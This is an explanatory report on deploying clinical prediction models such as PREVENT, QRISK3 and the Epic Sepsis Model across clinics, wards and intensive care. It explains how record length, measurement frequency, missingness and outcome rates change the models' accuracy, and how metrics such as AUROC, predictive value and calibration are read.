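# Deploying clinical prediction models in outpatient, general-ward and intensive-care settings: how the data differ and why accuracy changes

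## The three care settings and how prediction models are used in them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk of a health outcome from facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for both diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models, which estimate the chance that the patient will develop one. Many of these models run inside the electronic health record, the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its notes, orders and results, and can use only the data that staff and machines have recorded there.

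The contents of the record depend on the care setting, the kind of place where the model makes its prediction. The three main settings are outpatient clinics, general hospital wards and intensive care units (ICUs). The emergency department counts as a fourth because most hospital models also run there.

### One prediction or several hundred

A doctor deciding whether a clinic patient needs a cholesterol-lowering drug needs a single prediction. In the US, it comes from PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten and 30 years. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of that year's guideline on blood lipids, tells doctors to use PREVENT in place of the older Pooled Cohort Equations. The doctor enters the values from a visit and gets a percentage. According to a digest of the guideline by EBSCO, a publisher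 of clinical reference works, a ten-year risk below 3% is low, 3% to under 5% is borderline, 5% to under 10% is intermediate, and 10% or more is high. It may be years before anyone repeats the calculation, because the guideline recommends a cholesterol test only every five years.

Such a model issues no alerts, but its thresholds influence treatment for a very large number of people. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more US adults qualify for a statin under the new guideline, which adopted PREVENT and made other changes. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk and a raised 30-year risk.

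Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, calls for a different design because it can develop within hours. A sepsis model may recalculate the risk every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, from whatever data have arrived since the last run. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested one at four US health systems. The median patient received 11 predictions at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where most visits were short, and 93 at the University of Michigan.

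Every prediction has a horizon, the period after the prediction in which the outcome counts. PREVENT's horizon is 10 or 30 years. Wong and colleagues evaluated the same sepsis predictions over horizons of 4 hours, 12 hours and the rest of the hospital stay. A model that predicts repeatedly has to identify both which patients will fall ill and when.

A hospital model can make a prediction once or update it repeatedly. In an example from Sisk and colleagues, an ICU could use a patient's blood pressure and bilirubin (a blood marker of liver function) on admission to estimate the chance of survival to discharge once, or it could keep updating the estimate with every later measurement.

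### Patients, staff and warnings in each setting

Outpatients live at home and visit clinics for check-ups, long-term conditions or new complaints. They largely decide when measurements can happen by booking appointments, and the clinician decides what to measure. Sisk and colleagues note that people visit general practitioners more often when they are ill, and that the record then holds only what was relevant to that consultation. After seeing a high risk score, the doctor has weeks or months to prescribe a drug, order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

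Emergency departments take people who arrive unannounced, and staff may know almost nothing about them. A triage nurse sorts them by urgency, doctors order the first tests, and staff decide within hours whether to admit them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters (an encounter is one visit or one hospital stay) at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England. In 68.1% of them, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted to the same hospital. A single accuracy figure for a "hospital" model can therefore rest mainly on emergency visits, and it may not hold on a ward, since the sepsis model's accuracy differed by unit. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 39% and 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

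General wards hold patients who are ill enough to need a hospital bed but don't need a machine to keep an organ working. Each nurse looks after several patients and takes their vital signs on rounds, or more often if a patient looks unwell. Doctors order blood tests, commonly once a day. Serious deterioration is uncommon and often happens days after admission. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), 4.6% of 111,346 hospitalizations involved a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or an emergency team call, at a median of 4.4 days after admission.

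Most patients who suddenly get worse show measurable changes in the hours before, according to *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* (2026). A warning on a general ward is useful because staff can act on it during those hours, and hospitals set up rapid response teams to bring intensive care skills to the bedside in that time. Wards across NHS England watch for the changes with NEWS2, a score that experts designed using only vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) criticises NEWS2 for producing many false positives and leaving out age, frailty and laboratory results.

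The evidence that newer ward models help patients is not strong. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), software raised an alert in 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions, and staff were free to ignore it. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of those patients within 24 hours. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other patients with alerts. However, staff chose whom to reassess, so the two groups may have differed from the start in ways that statistical adjustment could not remove. In another hospital system, the software called the rapid response team automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises the evaluation by Nahass and colleagues, who found an association with fewer inpatient deaths and more team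 calls. This association does not establish that the automatic calls prevented deaths.

ICUs treat patients whose lungs, circulation or kidneys need continuous support. Monitors run continuously, a nurse often has only one or two patients, and staff order tests around the clock as the patient's condition changes. A warning can lead them to adjust the ventilator, fluids or drugs within minutes. But staff are already watching closely, so a warning adds less than it would on a ward, and there is no higher level of care to call on. Some outcomes predicted on wards also don't apply in the ICU. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, describe the Deterioration Index, a ward score that predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patients already in the ICU cannot be transferred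 there, so a hospital that used the score in its ICU would have to change the outcome it predicts.

Much published research uses ICU records because two large collections are open to qualified researchers. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an ICU at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022, with 94,458 ICU stays. The *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) holds over 200,000 ICU admissions from 2014 and 2015 at 208 US hospitals that shared a remote monitoring service. Neither is a sample of ordinary clinic care. MIMIC-IV does contain ward data, but it excludes patients who came in for planned surgery and never entered that hospital's emergency department or ICU.

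### Three invented patients

The table gives a few lines from the records of three invented patients at the moment when a model makes a prediction.

| | Clinic patient, 58, type 2 diabetes | Ward patient, 67, two days after bowel surgery | ICU patient, 71, pneumonia, on a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record so far | 11 years, 26 visits | 2 days, plus one visit before surgery | 30 hours |
| Sample entries | March: blood pressure 142/86, HbA1c (average blood sugar) 7.8%. October: blood pressure 138/84, no blood test | 06:00: pulse 88, temperature 37.4 °C. 10:00: pulse 96, temperature 37.9 °C. One blood panel each morning | 06:00, 07:00, 08:00: pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, ventilator settings. Blood gases at 06:10 and 11:40 |
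| Absent | Cholesterol for the past three years | Lactate (a blood sign of poor circulation) | Usual blood pressure, smoking history |
| Prediction | Heart attack or stroke within ten years | ICU transfer or death during the stay | Death in hospital |

The three records differ most visibly in length, from 11 years for the clinic patient to 30 hours for the ICU patient. Measurements are more frequent in the ICU, where blood pressure is recorded every hour rather than twice a year. All three records lack some values that a model expects, a problem called missingness, but for different reasons. The clinic patient skipped a blood test, the surgical team saw no need to measure lactate, and the ventilated patient could not answer questions about smoking.

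The remaining property is the outcome rate, the proportion of patients who go on to have the event. Rates are comparable only for the same event over the same period, and even then they can differ widely. Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 0.3% of emergency visits that ended without admission and in 10.0% of those that led to a hospital stay. Length, measurement frequency, missingness and outcome rate make up a care setting's data regime.

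The clinic patient also shows how a prediction's use depends on treatment rules. According to EBSCO's summary of the 2026 guideline, people with diabetes aged 40 to 75 should take at least a moderate-intensity statin whatever their calculated risk. This patient's PREVENT score therefore affects how intensive the treatment should be but has little bearing on whether to start it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

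This report uses the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, as its running example because it appears in so much of the evidence. It is the best known of the ready-made prediction models that Epic Systems, an American company, offers its hospital customers. Epic's record software had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to a figure that Patel and colleagues cite. The model scores every adult in the emergency department or a hospital bed from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert can prompt the clinician to consider treatment for sepsis.

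Version 1, from 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. The weights were the same at every hospital. The inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. Wong and colleagues list the use of these orders among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere.

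Version 2 followed in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It draws on age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of care. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues explain that at Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the structure and the list of inputs, and the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. The hospitals then ran it silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff.

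Local training is optional. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadapted "global" version at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston. Two hospitals that both report using version 2 may therefore be running different models, and the same score may not mean the same thing at both. Even among the four locally tuned systems that Wong and colleagues compared, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37.

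Adoption has been shifting towards the newer version. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### How to read the accuracy figures

The Tufts results supply most of the definitions. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 and counted each of 31,951 hospital stays once, by its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset). Their published rates imply roughly these counts:

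| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| Score stayed below 25 | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 650 of 1,049 (62%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 27,070 of 30,902 (87.6%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the outcome, here 650 of 4,480 (14.5%), or about six false alerts for every true one. The PPV is low despite the fairly high specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 29 to one.

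All three figures change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89, so given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher about 89 times in 100.

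The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (another name for PPV) against sensitivity, and it depends on how common the outcome is. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate. In the same study, the AUPRC was 0.24 when 2.9% of encounters had sepsis. When the researchers used a narrower definition of sepsis, which only 1.2% of encounters met, the AUROC rose to 0.94 and the AUPRC fell to 0.16. A reader could not tell from either number alone whether the model had done better or worse.

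Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should have the event. The sepsis model's raw score cannot be used to judge calibration, because a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk. In the clinic, poor calibration directly changes treatment. If a heart risk equation overstated everyone's risk by half, a patient with a true ten-year risk of 4% would appear at 6% and move from borderline to intermediate risk. The AUROC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change.

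External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place, period or setting that its developers did not use to build it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54, which is little better than chance, to 0.72.

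## How much of a patient's history and future each setting records

Before looking at a model's accuracy, a deployer has to write down the prediction time, look-back window and horizon that its developers chose. The prediction time is when the model runs. The look-back window is the period before then from which the model takes its inputs, and the horizon is the period afterwards in which it predicts whether an event will occur. Some developers leave a gap between the prediction time and the horizon, so that predicting an event too late for staff to prevent it doesn't count towards the model's accuracy.

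These choices can change the apparent accuracy as much as the choice of algorithm does. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) used 19,976 admissions to general wards in Denmark to set up the same sepsis problem in several ways, always with a 12-hour look-back. When the prediction was made exactly 12 hours before sepsis began, or at a random moment for patients who never had it, the best AUROC was 0.91. When the model ran every six hours and predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next 12, the best AUROC was 0.76.

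Only the second model could run in a hospital, because nobody on a ward knows when a patient is 12 hours away from sepsis. The first had also learned, wrongly, that a high blood oxygen level is a sign of sepsis. Predictions must be made at times that staff or software can recognise as they arrive, such as an admission, a fixed hour or a nurse's round. When the researchers ran the model each time staff recorded an early warning score, the best AUROC was 0.78.

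### Years in the clinic, days in hospital

General practice offers the longest records, but many cover only a few years. *Data Resource Profile* (Herrett, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a UK database of 11.3 million patients. Its records cover each patient only from their first to their last contact with a participating practice. The median follow-up was 5.1 years, and a quarter of patients had less than 1.8 years. Patients who were still registered had a median of 9.4 years.

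A hospital stay is far shorter. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7.2 days for a set of MIMIC-IV hospital stays that included intensive care. The ward patients described earlier who deteriorated did so at a median of 4.4 days. In the ICU, the record before an event may be even shorter. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (Yadgarov, Rebrova and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis began at a median of 35 hours in two large collections of US intensive care records. Half of those patients had less than a day and a half of ICU data before sepsis began.

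Prediction horizons are also shorter in settings where records cover less time. In the review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, most hospital models predicted deterioration between 30 minutes and 72 hours ahead. A longer horizon gives staff more time to respond but makes the prediction harder. One model in the review had an AUROC of 0.88 at the time of the event and 0.74 four hours earlier.

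In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released the coded records of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients, including clinic visits as well as hospital stays. They report 95.2 times as many encounters per patient as in MIMIC-IV, the Boston emergency and intensive care dataset, but only 2.3 times as many events (coded entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results). MIMIC-IV therefore has about 41 times as many events per encounter (95.2 ÷ 2.3).

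The table works out what those ratios imply. It adds the 3.67 million patients in the Stanford database from which the researchers drew EHRSHOT.

| Average | EHRSHOT | Whole Stanford database | MIMIC-IV (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per patient | 136 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Events per patient | 6,174 | 706 | about 2,700 |
| Events per encounter | 45 | 25 | about 1,900 |

The exact figures depend on how each database defines an encounter or an event, but the difference between settings is too large for those definitions to explain fully. A model built on MIMIC-IV learns from one or two episodes per patient, each with a great many recorded events, while a model for clinics has to learn from dozens of visits with few events each.

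The researchers chose EHRSHOT's patients to supply enough positive cases for 15 prediction tasks, so these patients are not a sample of ordinary outpatients. They have almost nine times as many events as the average Stanford patient (middle column). The average Stanford patient has about a quarter as many events as a MIMIC-IV patient, which reverses the published comparison between EHRSHOT and MIMIC-IV. Even the tasks that look most like clinic work, such as predicting a first diagnosis of high blood pressure within a year, start on the day a patient leaves hospital.

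EHRSHOT's "timeline length", which averages 59 years, runs from the patient's date of birth to the last recorded event, so it is close to the patient's age rather than the length of their record. The source database covers 1990 to February 2023, so no patient has more than about 33 years of usable look-back.

### Ten-year risk when most patients leave sooner

When a model predicts risk over ten years, most patients' records stop before the ten years are up. This problem is rare with hospital models. QRISK3, the UK counterpart of PREVENT in the US, shows how developers deal with it. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built it from the records of 7.9 million people at 981 English general practices. Nobody in the study had cardiovascular disease or took a statin at the start.

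Each patient entered the study on the latest of four dates: 1 January 1998, their 25th birthday, one year after they joined the practice, or one year after the practice installed its computer system. The one-year wait gave the practice some time to record a new patient's history. Diagnoses and the latest blood pressure could come from any date before entry, but the study calculated blood pressure variability from readings over the previous five years. A drug counted only if the patient had at least two prescriptions for it, the latest within 28 days before entry.

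Cholesterol was an exception, because the researchers used the value measured closest to the entry date, even if it came afterwards, as long as the patient had not yet developed heart disease or started a statin. This is a practical way to handle infrequent testing, but a doctor using the finished model won't have future results.

Follow-up ended when a patient developed cardiovascular disease, died or left the practice, or when the data ran out. Median follow-up was 4.4 years, and only 27% of patients were followed for ten years or more. Patients whose follow-up ended early without the disease were censored, meaning the researchers knew only that it had not appeared by then.

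An invented group of 1,000 patients shows why it matters. In the first five years, 40 develop heart disease. At the five-year mark, 480 of the remaining 960 move away. Of the 480 who stay, 24 develop heart disease in the next five years. There are three ways to calculate the ten-year risk:

| Treatment of the 480 who left | Calculation | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assume they stayed healthy | 64 ÷ 1,000 | 6.4% |
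| Delete them | 64 ÷ 520 | 12.3% |
| Count them only while they were under observation | 1 − (960/1,000 × 456/480) | 8.8% |

The first method misses any heart disease that appeared after patients moved, and the second discards healthy years that the practice observed. The third method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, calculates the share of patients still under observation who got through each period without heart disease, then multiplies those shares together.

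QRISK3 uses a Cox model, which estimates how much each input multiplies the hazard, the rate of new disease among people still free of it. If 95% of people with baseline characteristics stay free of disease for ten years, a patient with twice their hazard has a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%.

Both methods assume that people who leave have the same future risk as similar people who stay. This is reasonable for someone who changes jobs but doubtful for someone who moves into a nursing home. Herrett and colleagues note that some residential homes are missing from UK primary care records.

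Death from another cause needs to be handled differently from moving away. If the 480 patients had died of cancer instead of moving away, they could no longer have developed heart disease, so the true ten-year risk would be 6.4%. The Kaplan-Meier calculation would still give 8.8%, because it treats the patients who died as if they could still have developed heart disease without it being recorded. An event that rules out the outcome is called a competing risk, and ignoring it inflates predictions most for old and very ill patients.

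QRISK3 treated deaths from other causes as ordinary censoring, but its successor, QR4, models them separately. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, fitted two Cox models to the records of 9.98 million people, one for cardiovascular disease and one for death from other causes. For each short interval, the method multiplies the probability that the patient has so far avoided both events by the rate of cardiovascular disease, then adds up the results to get the ten-year risk. In the invented group, the first five years contribute 4% and the next five contribute 2.4% (5% of the 48% still alive and free of cardiovascular disease), which gives the correct total of 6.4%.

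In practice the change was modest. Among women in England, the C statistic, a version of the AUROC for data with censoring, was 0.864 for QR4 and 0.862 for QRISK3. Compared with QRISK3, QR4 moved 2.6% of people in the English test group across the 10% high-risk threshold, nearly all of them downwards. Most of that shift came from refitting the model to newer data. QR4 moved only 0.5% of people across the threshold when compared with a refitted model that used QRISK3's inputs and did not allow for competing risks, and that figure includes the effect of QR4's new inputs, such as lung disease and some cancers.

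A prediction horizon is also useful only if the records capture the outcomes within it. About a quarter of the cardiovascular events in the QRISK3 study were in general practice records but not in hospital or death records. General practice records alone may also miss events. They were all the QR4 team had when they tested their model in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the predictions fitted worse there, which the team attributed to missing outcomes.

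If a hospital model predicts cardiac arrest on the ward, a patient who goes home on day three can no longer have that outcome. Developers who treat discharge as ordinary censoring assume that patients well enough to go home have the same risk as those still in hospital. If the outcome is readmission within 30 days, the hospital's own records will miss patients readmitted elsewhere.

### Where the hospital clock starts

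A hospital stay can include several units, so "hours since admission" can correctly be counted from arrival at the hospital or from entry to a later unit. Suppose a patient reaches the emergency department at 08:00 on Monday, moves to a ward at 18:00 and enters the ICU at 02:00 on Wednesday. At 08:00 on Wednesday, it has been 48 hours since the patient arrived at the hospital, 38 since the move to the ward and six since entry to the ICU.

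The time window determines which of a patient's data a model uses. *Incorporating repeated measurements into prediction models in the critical care setting* distinguishes static windows, which supply one prediction, from dynamic windows, which move forward during the patient's stay. A common static design predicts death from the first 24 hours in the ICU. For a patient who arrives at the emergency department on Monday morning and moves from the ward to the ICU at 02:00 on Wednesday, software that starts the 24 hours on arrival at the emergency department will close the window on Tuesday morning, before the deterioration that led to intensive care. A dynamic window can also miss data if the software opens a new encounter at each transfer. At 08:00 on Wednesday, a model with a 12-hour look-back will then have only six hours of data, without the ward's records from 20:00 to 02:00.

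Setting the prediction time by the calendar creates smaller differences of the same kind. One EHRSHOT task predicts transfer to the ICU at 23:59 on the day of admission. By then, a patient admitted at 01:00 has almost 23 hours of hospital data, while a patient admitted at 23:00 has about one hour.

Time since admission can itself become a strong predictor. Many sepsis cases begin in the emergency department, so risk is high in the first hours. Later, healthier patients go home, leaving a sicker group. A model can learn this pattern and rank patients partly by how long ago they were admitted. Elapsed time is informative, but it reflects the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition. At a hospital where patients wait a day in the emergency department for a bed, a patient two hours into a ward stay is at a later stage of illness than one at a hospital with shorter waits. A deployer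 can measure the model's dependence on elapsed time by ranking patients on that alone and comparing the resulting AUROC with the model's.

Transfers between hospitals make time since admission an even less reliable measure of how long a patient has been ill. Yadgarov and colleagues built a sepsis model for a Russian centre that specialises in long critical illness. More than 98% of its patients came from other ICUs, so they were already well into their illness when the centre admitted them. They stayed for a median of 42 days, and sepsis began a median of 233 hours after admission, compared with 35 hours in the US data. The model used three hours of vital signs and 12 hours of laboratory results to predict sepsis within six hours. Its AUROC was 0.75 on the centre's held-out patients (the published figure of 0.82 includes patients used for training) and 0.47 at a US hospital, slightly worse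 than chance. The two groups also differed in other ways, including age and blood counts, so the study can't show how much of the fall was due to timing.

In a study of ward sepsis in St. Louis, 46.3% of encounters had no earlier admission on record. A model that uses earlier diagnoses or past use of care will usually treat an empty history as a healthy one, so a new patient with long-standing diabetes will look like a person without it. Adding the length of the available record as an input lets the model distinguish a missing history from a healthy one, provided that the training data included new patients.

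### Requiring a minimum stay

Researchers often keep only patients who stayed for some minimum time, such as 48 hours in the ICU, so that every record has enough data. This excludes both patients who died early and those who recovered quickly.

Suppose an ICU admits 1,000 patients. Within 48 hours, 50 die and 450 leave alive and survive. Of the 500 who remain, 75 die later. Excluding stays shorter than 48 hours raises the death rate only from 12.5% to 15%, but it removes the earliest 40% of deaths. It also removes the patients who were easiest to recognise as safe. A model developed on the remaining 500 is trained without either group, and its reported accuracy doesn't cover them.

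Whether a minimum-stay rule matters depends on when the model runs. If it runs at hour 48, every patient still in the unit has stayed that long, so a 48-hour minimum selects exactly the patients whom staff want to score. If it runs at admission or every hour from the start, the rule depends on a length of stay that is not yet known. Lauritsen and colleagues excluded ward stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, and they say that a hospital could not reproduce this with live patients. The Russian centre's model also required a stay of at least 24 hours. A deployer should check the study's inclusion criteria for a minimum stay and, if the model will run earlier than that, test it on every admission.

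### How much history helps

The older parts of long records often add little to prediction. Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times*, built 1,400 models from five US databases for people starting blood pressure drugs. The models predicted stroke, gastrointestinal bleeding, diabetes or kidney impairment over the next year, using look-backs that ranged from 14 days to all available history. Within any one database, the choice of look-back changed the AUROC by less than 0.04, and one year of history was usually enough.

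They also give a reason to avoid using "all available history" in a model that will be moved to another database. One database may hold two years per patient and another 20, so the same input means different things in each. Most databases can supply a fixed one-year window. However, their models recorded only whether a condition or drug appeared in the window, and treated a diagnosis from last week like one from ten years ago. In *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning*, models given the time since earlier events stayed more accurate over horizons of one to five years than models given yes-or-no histories.

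Newer models read the record as a sequence, much as a language model reads text, and can in principle learn which old events matter. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the sequence they need by training four types of model on 2.5 million patients' records and comparing them on 14 EHRSHOT tasks. The best was Mamba, a design that handles long sequences with relatively little computation. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.807 when reading up to 16,000 coded entries, against 0.777 for the best earlier model, which read 512. The two models also differ in design, so the gain can't all be attributed to the extra history. Mamba and one other design improved as they read more, but a third, Hyena, got sharply worse beyond 4,000 entries.

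The same study examined how prediction error varied with repetition and irregular timing in real records. Clinics often copy a diagnosis forward from visit to visit, which fills the sequence with repeats, and the gaps between entries range from seconds to years. The study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For the earlier model, error was 14% higher in the quarter of patients with the most irregular records than in the quarter with the most regular. The difference between the most and least repetitive quarters was 24%.

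Longer input lowered the error in every group, but it did not narrow Mamba's relative gap between them. With both 1,000 and 16,000 entries, Mamba's error was 23% higher for the most repetitive records than for the least. The researchers describe the longer models as more robust, which is a broader claim than these figures support. Some of the gap may come from the patients rather than the format, since the Brier score tends to rise as an outcome becomes more common and people with repetitive records may be sicker.

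Later work uses general language models, which handle long histories poorly for other reasons. Cui and colleagues found that these models mixed up the order of events, misjudged trends and used old data from outside the relevant period. Training on examples spread across the whole timeline improved results by 7.3% on questions written by doctors. More than half of those questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's record.

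In *EHR-RAG*, Cao, Chen and Guo (2026) had a language model search the record for relevant entries instead of reading a truncated version. They made the search favour the earliest and most recent events, reasoning that the onset of a disease can matter as much as its latest stage. On four EHRSHOT tasks, the method improved on the best competing language-model method by an average of 10.76% in Macro-F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. The gain was smallest for predicting a long hospital stay (3.63%) and largest for predicting a heart attack within a year of discharge (16.46%).

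## How often patients are measured

A look-back window of fixed length can hold very different amounts of data. In 24 hours, a ward nurse may take a patient's pulse four times, while an ICU monitor stores a value every few minutes. Laboratory tests also follow a different schedule from vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level). This is because a nurse or a machine can take vital signs at the bedside, while a laboratory test needs an order and usually a blood sample.

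### Vital signs

In clinics, measurements depend on visits, which are irregular. Rose, Abu Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-level predictors of temporal regularity of primary care visits*, studied 70,095 Israeli patients aged 40 or over with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For each patient, they divided the standard deviation of the gaps between visits by the average gap. Evenly spaced visits would score 0, and visits at random times would score about 1. The median was 0.93. At that score, a patient who came every 60 days on average would have gaps with a standard deviation of about 56 days. The researchers needed two years of records because too many patients had fewer than three visits in a single year. A visit also doesn't guarantee a measurement, since the study counted consultations by phone, video and text message.

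Ward nurses measure most patients in rounds. Noë, Bullock and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards*, analysed 244,131 sets of observations from eight Welsh wards in 2019. After each set, handheld software calculated the patient's NEWS (the forerunner of NEWS2) and displayed when the next set was due. Nurses did two rounds a day on wards where most patients were due every 12 hours, and three or four where most were due every six to eight hours. Only 4% of observations took place between midnight and 05:00, when staff let patients sleep.

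Actual intervals often differed from the planned ones. The published counts imply that nurses took 58% of observations on time (50% to 75% depending on the ward) and missed about 20,000 altogether. They measured some patients early and others late to fit them into a round. The study found no such grouping among patients with a NEWS of 3 or more, whose observations followed their individual schedules more closely. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* (Ironside-Smith, Noë and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range of required intervals as 15 minutes to 12 hours. Nurses typically measure a patient every hour after an abnormal reading.

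Other hospitals have different habits:

- In Oxford, Mahdi, Watkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Circadian Blood Pressure Variations Computed From 1.7 Million Measurements*, found a median of 27 blood pressure readings over 4.7 days, or nearly six a day, in 41,455 admissions.
- In a community hospital in Arizona, Ghosh, Eshelman and colleagues (2017), in *Description of vital signs data measurement frequency in a medical/surgical unit*, found that nurses most often took pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature six times a day, but recorded level of consciousness only once. Patients who died or moved to a higher level of care were more likely to have over 15 readings in a day.
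- On a Dutch surgical ward, Leenen, Rasing and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, describe one routine check a day.

A model that moves from one general ward to another may therefore face a sixfold difference in how often patients are measured. Readings also vary with the time of day. In the Oxford data, systolic blood pressure averaged 130 mmHg between 05:00 and 06:00 and 125 mmHg between 09:00 and 10:00. On the Welsh surgical and medical wards, the morning round peaked between 05:00 and 07:00, while on the rehabilitation wards it ran from 07:00 to midday. Two wards with similar patients could record different morning pressures simply because their rounds take place at different times.

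ICU vital signs come from nurses' charts and directly from monitors. Pollard and colleagues report that nurses in the eICU database usually chart vital signs every hour. Monitors supply a value every minute, and the database stores the median of each five-minute period. Patients with monitor data have an average of 759 stored heart rates, equal to about 63 hours. Only 23% of eICU patients have continuous blood pressure from a line in an artery, and only 10% have temperature from a monitor. HiRID, a collection of more than 33,000 ICU admissions in Bern, holds most vital signs at two-minute intervals, whereas MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, has at most one value an hour (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, 2021).

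### Laboratory tests

Laboratory results are much less frequent in every setting. In HiRID they arrive every couple of hours at best, so a patient has at least 60 pulse readings for each result of a given test. In clinics the gap between results can be years, even for people with chronic disease. About 4% of the Israeli patients had no kidney function result in two years, and 1.1% had none in four.

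| | Vital signs | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | At some visits, weeks or months apart | Months or years apart |
| General ward | One to six times a day, hourly or more often if the patient worsens | Commonly once a day |
| ICU, nurses' charts | Usually hourly | Every couple of hours at best |
| ICU, monitor data | Every two to five minutes | None |

### What frequency does to a model's inputs

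Many models need readings at regular intervals, so software first groups the measurements into equal time intervals. Yèche and colleagues divide each stay into five-minute bins and keep the last value measured in each. If a bin has no reading, they carry forward the most recent earlier value. They can then add four summaries of each variable's history: the minimum, maximum, mean and proportion of bins that held a real reading.

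When vital signs are recorded every two minutes, nearly every five-minute bin holds a reading. A ward patient measured every six hours would fill four of the day's 288 bins. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* (2026) uses an hourly grid for MIMIC-III. That grid would help only partly, because 20 of the ward patient's 24 daily bins would still be empty.

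Carrying values forward hides these gaps. If a nurse takes a pulse at 21:00 and again at 05:00, a model that runs at 04:45 uses a reading almost eight hours old as the current value. When readings are evenly spaced, the latest one is on average half an interval old, which is three hours for six-hourly readings and 30 minutes for hourly ones. The Epic Sepsis Model runs every 15 minutes, so it would produce 24 scores from the same pulse if pulse were measured every six hours. If the patient got worse during that time, the scores could change only through other inputs.

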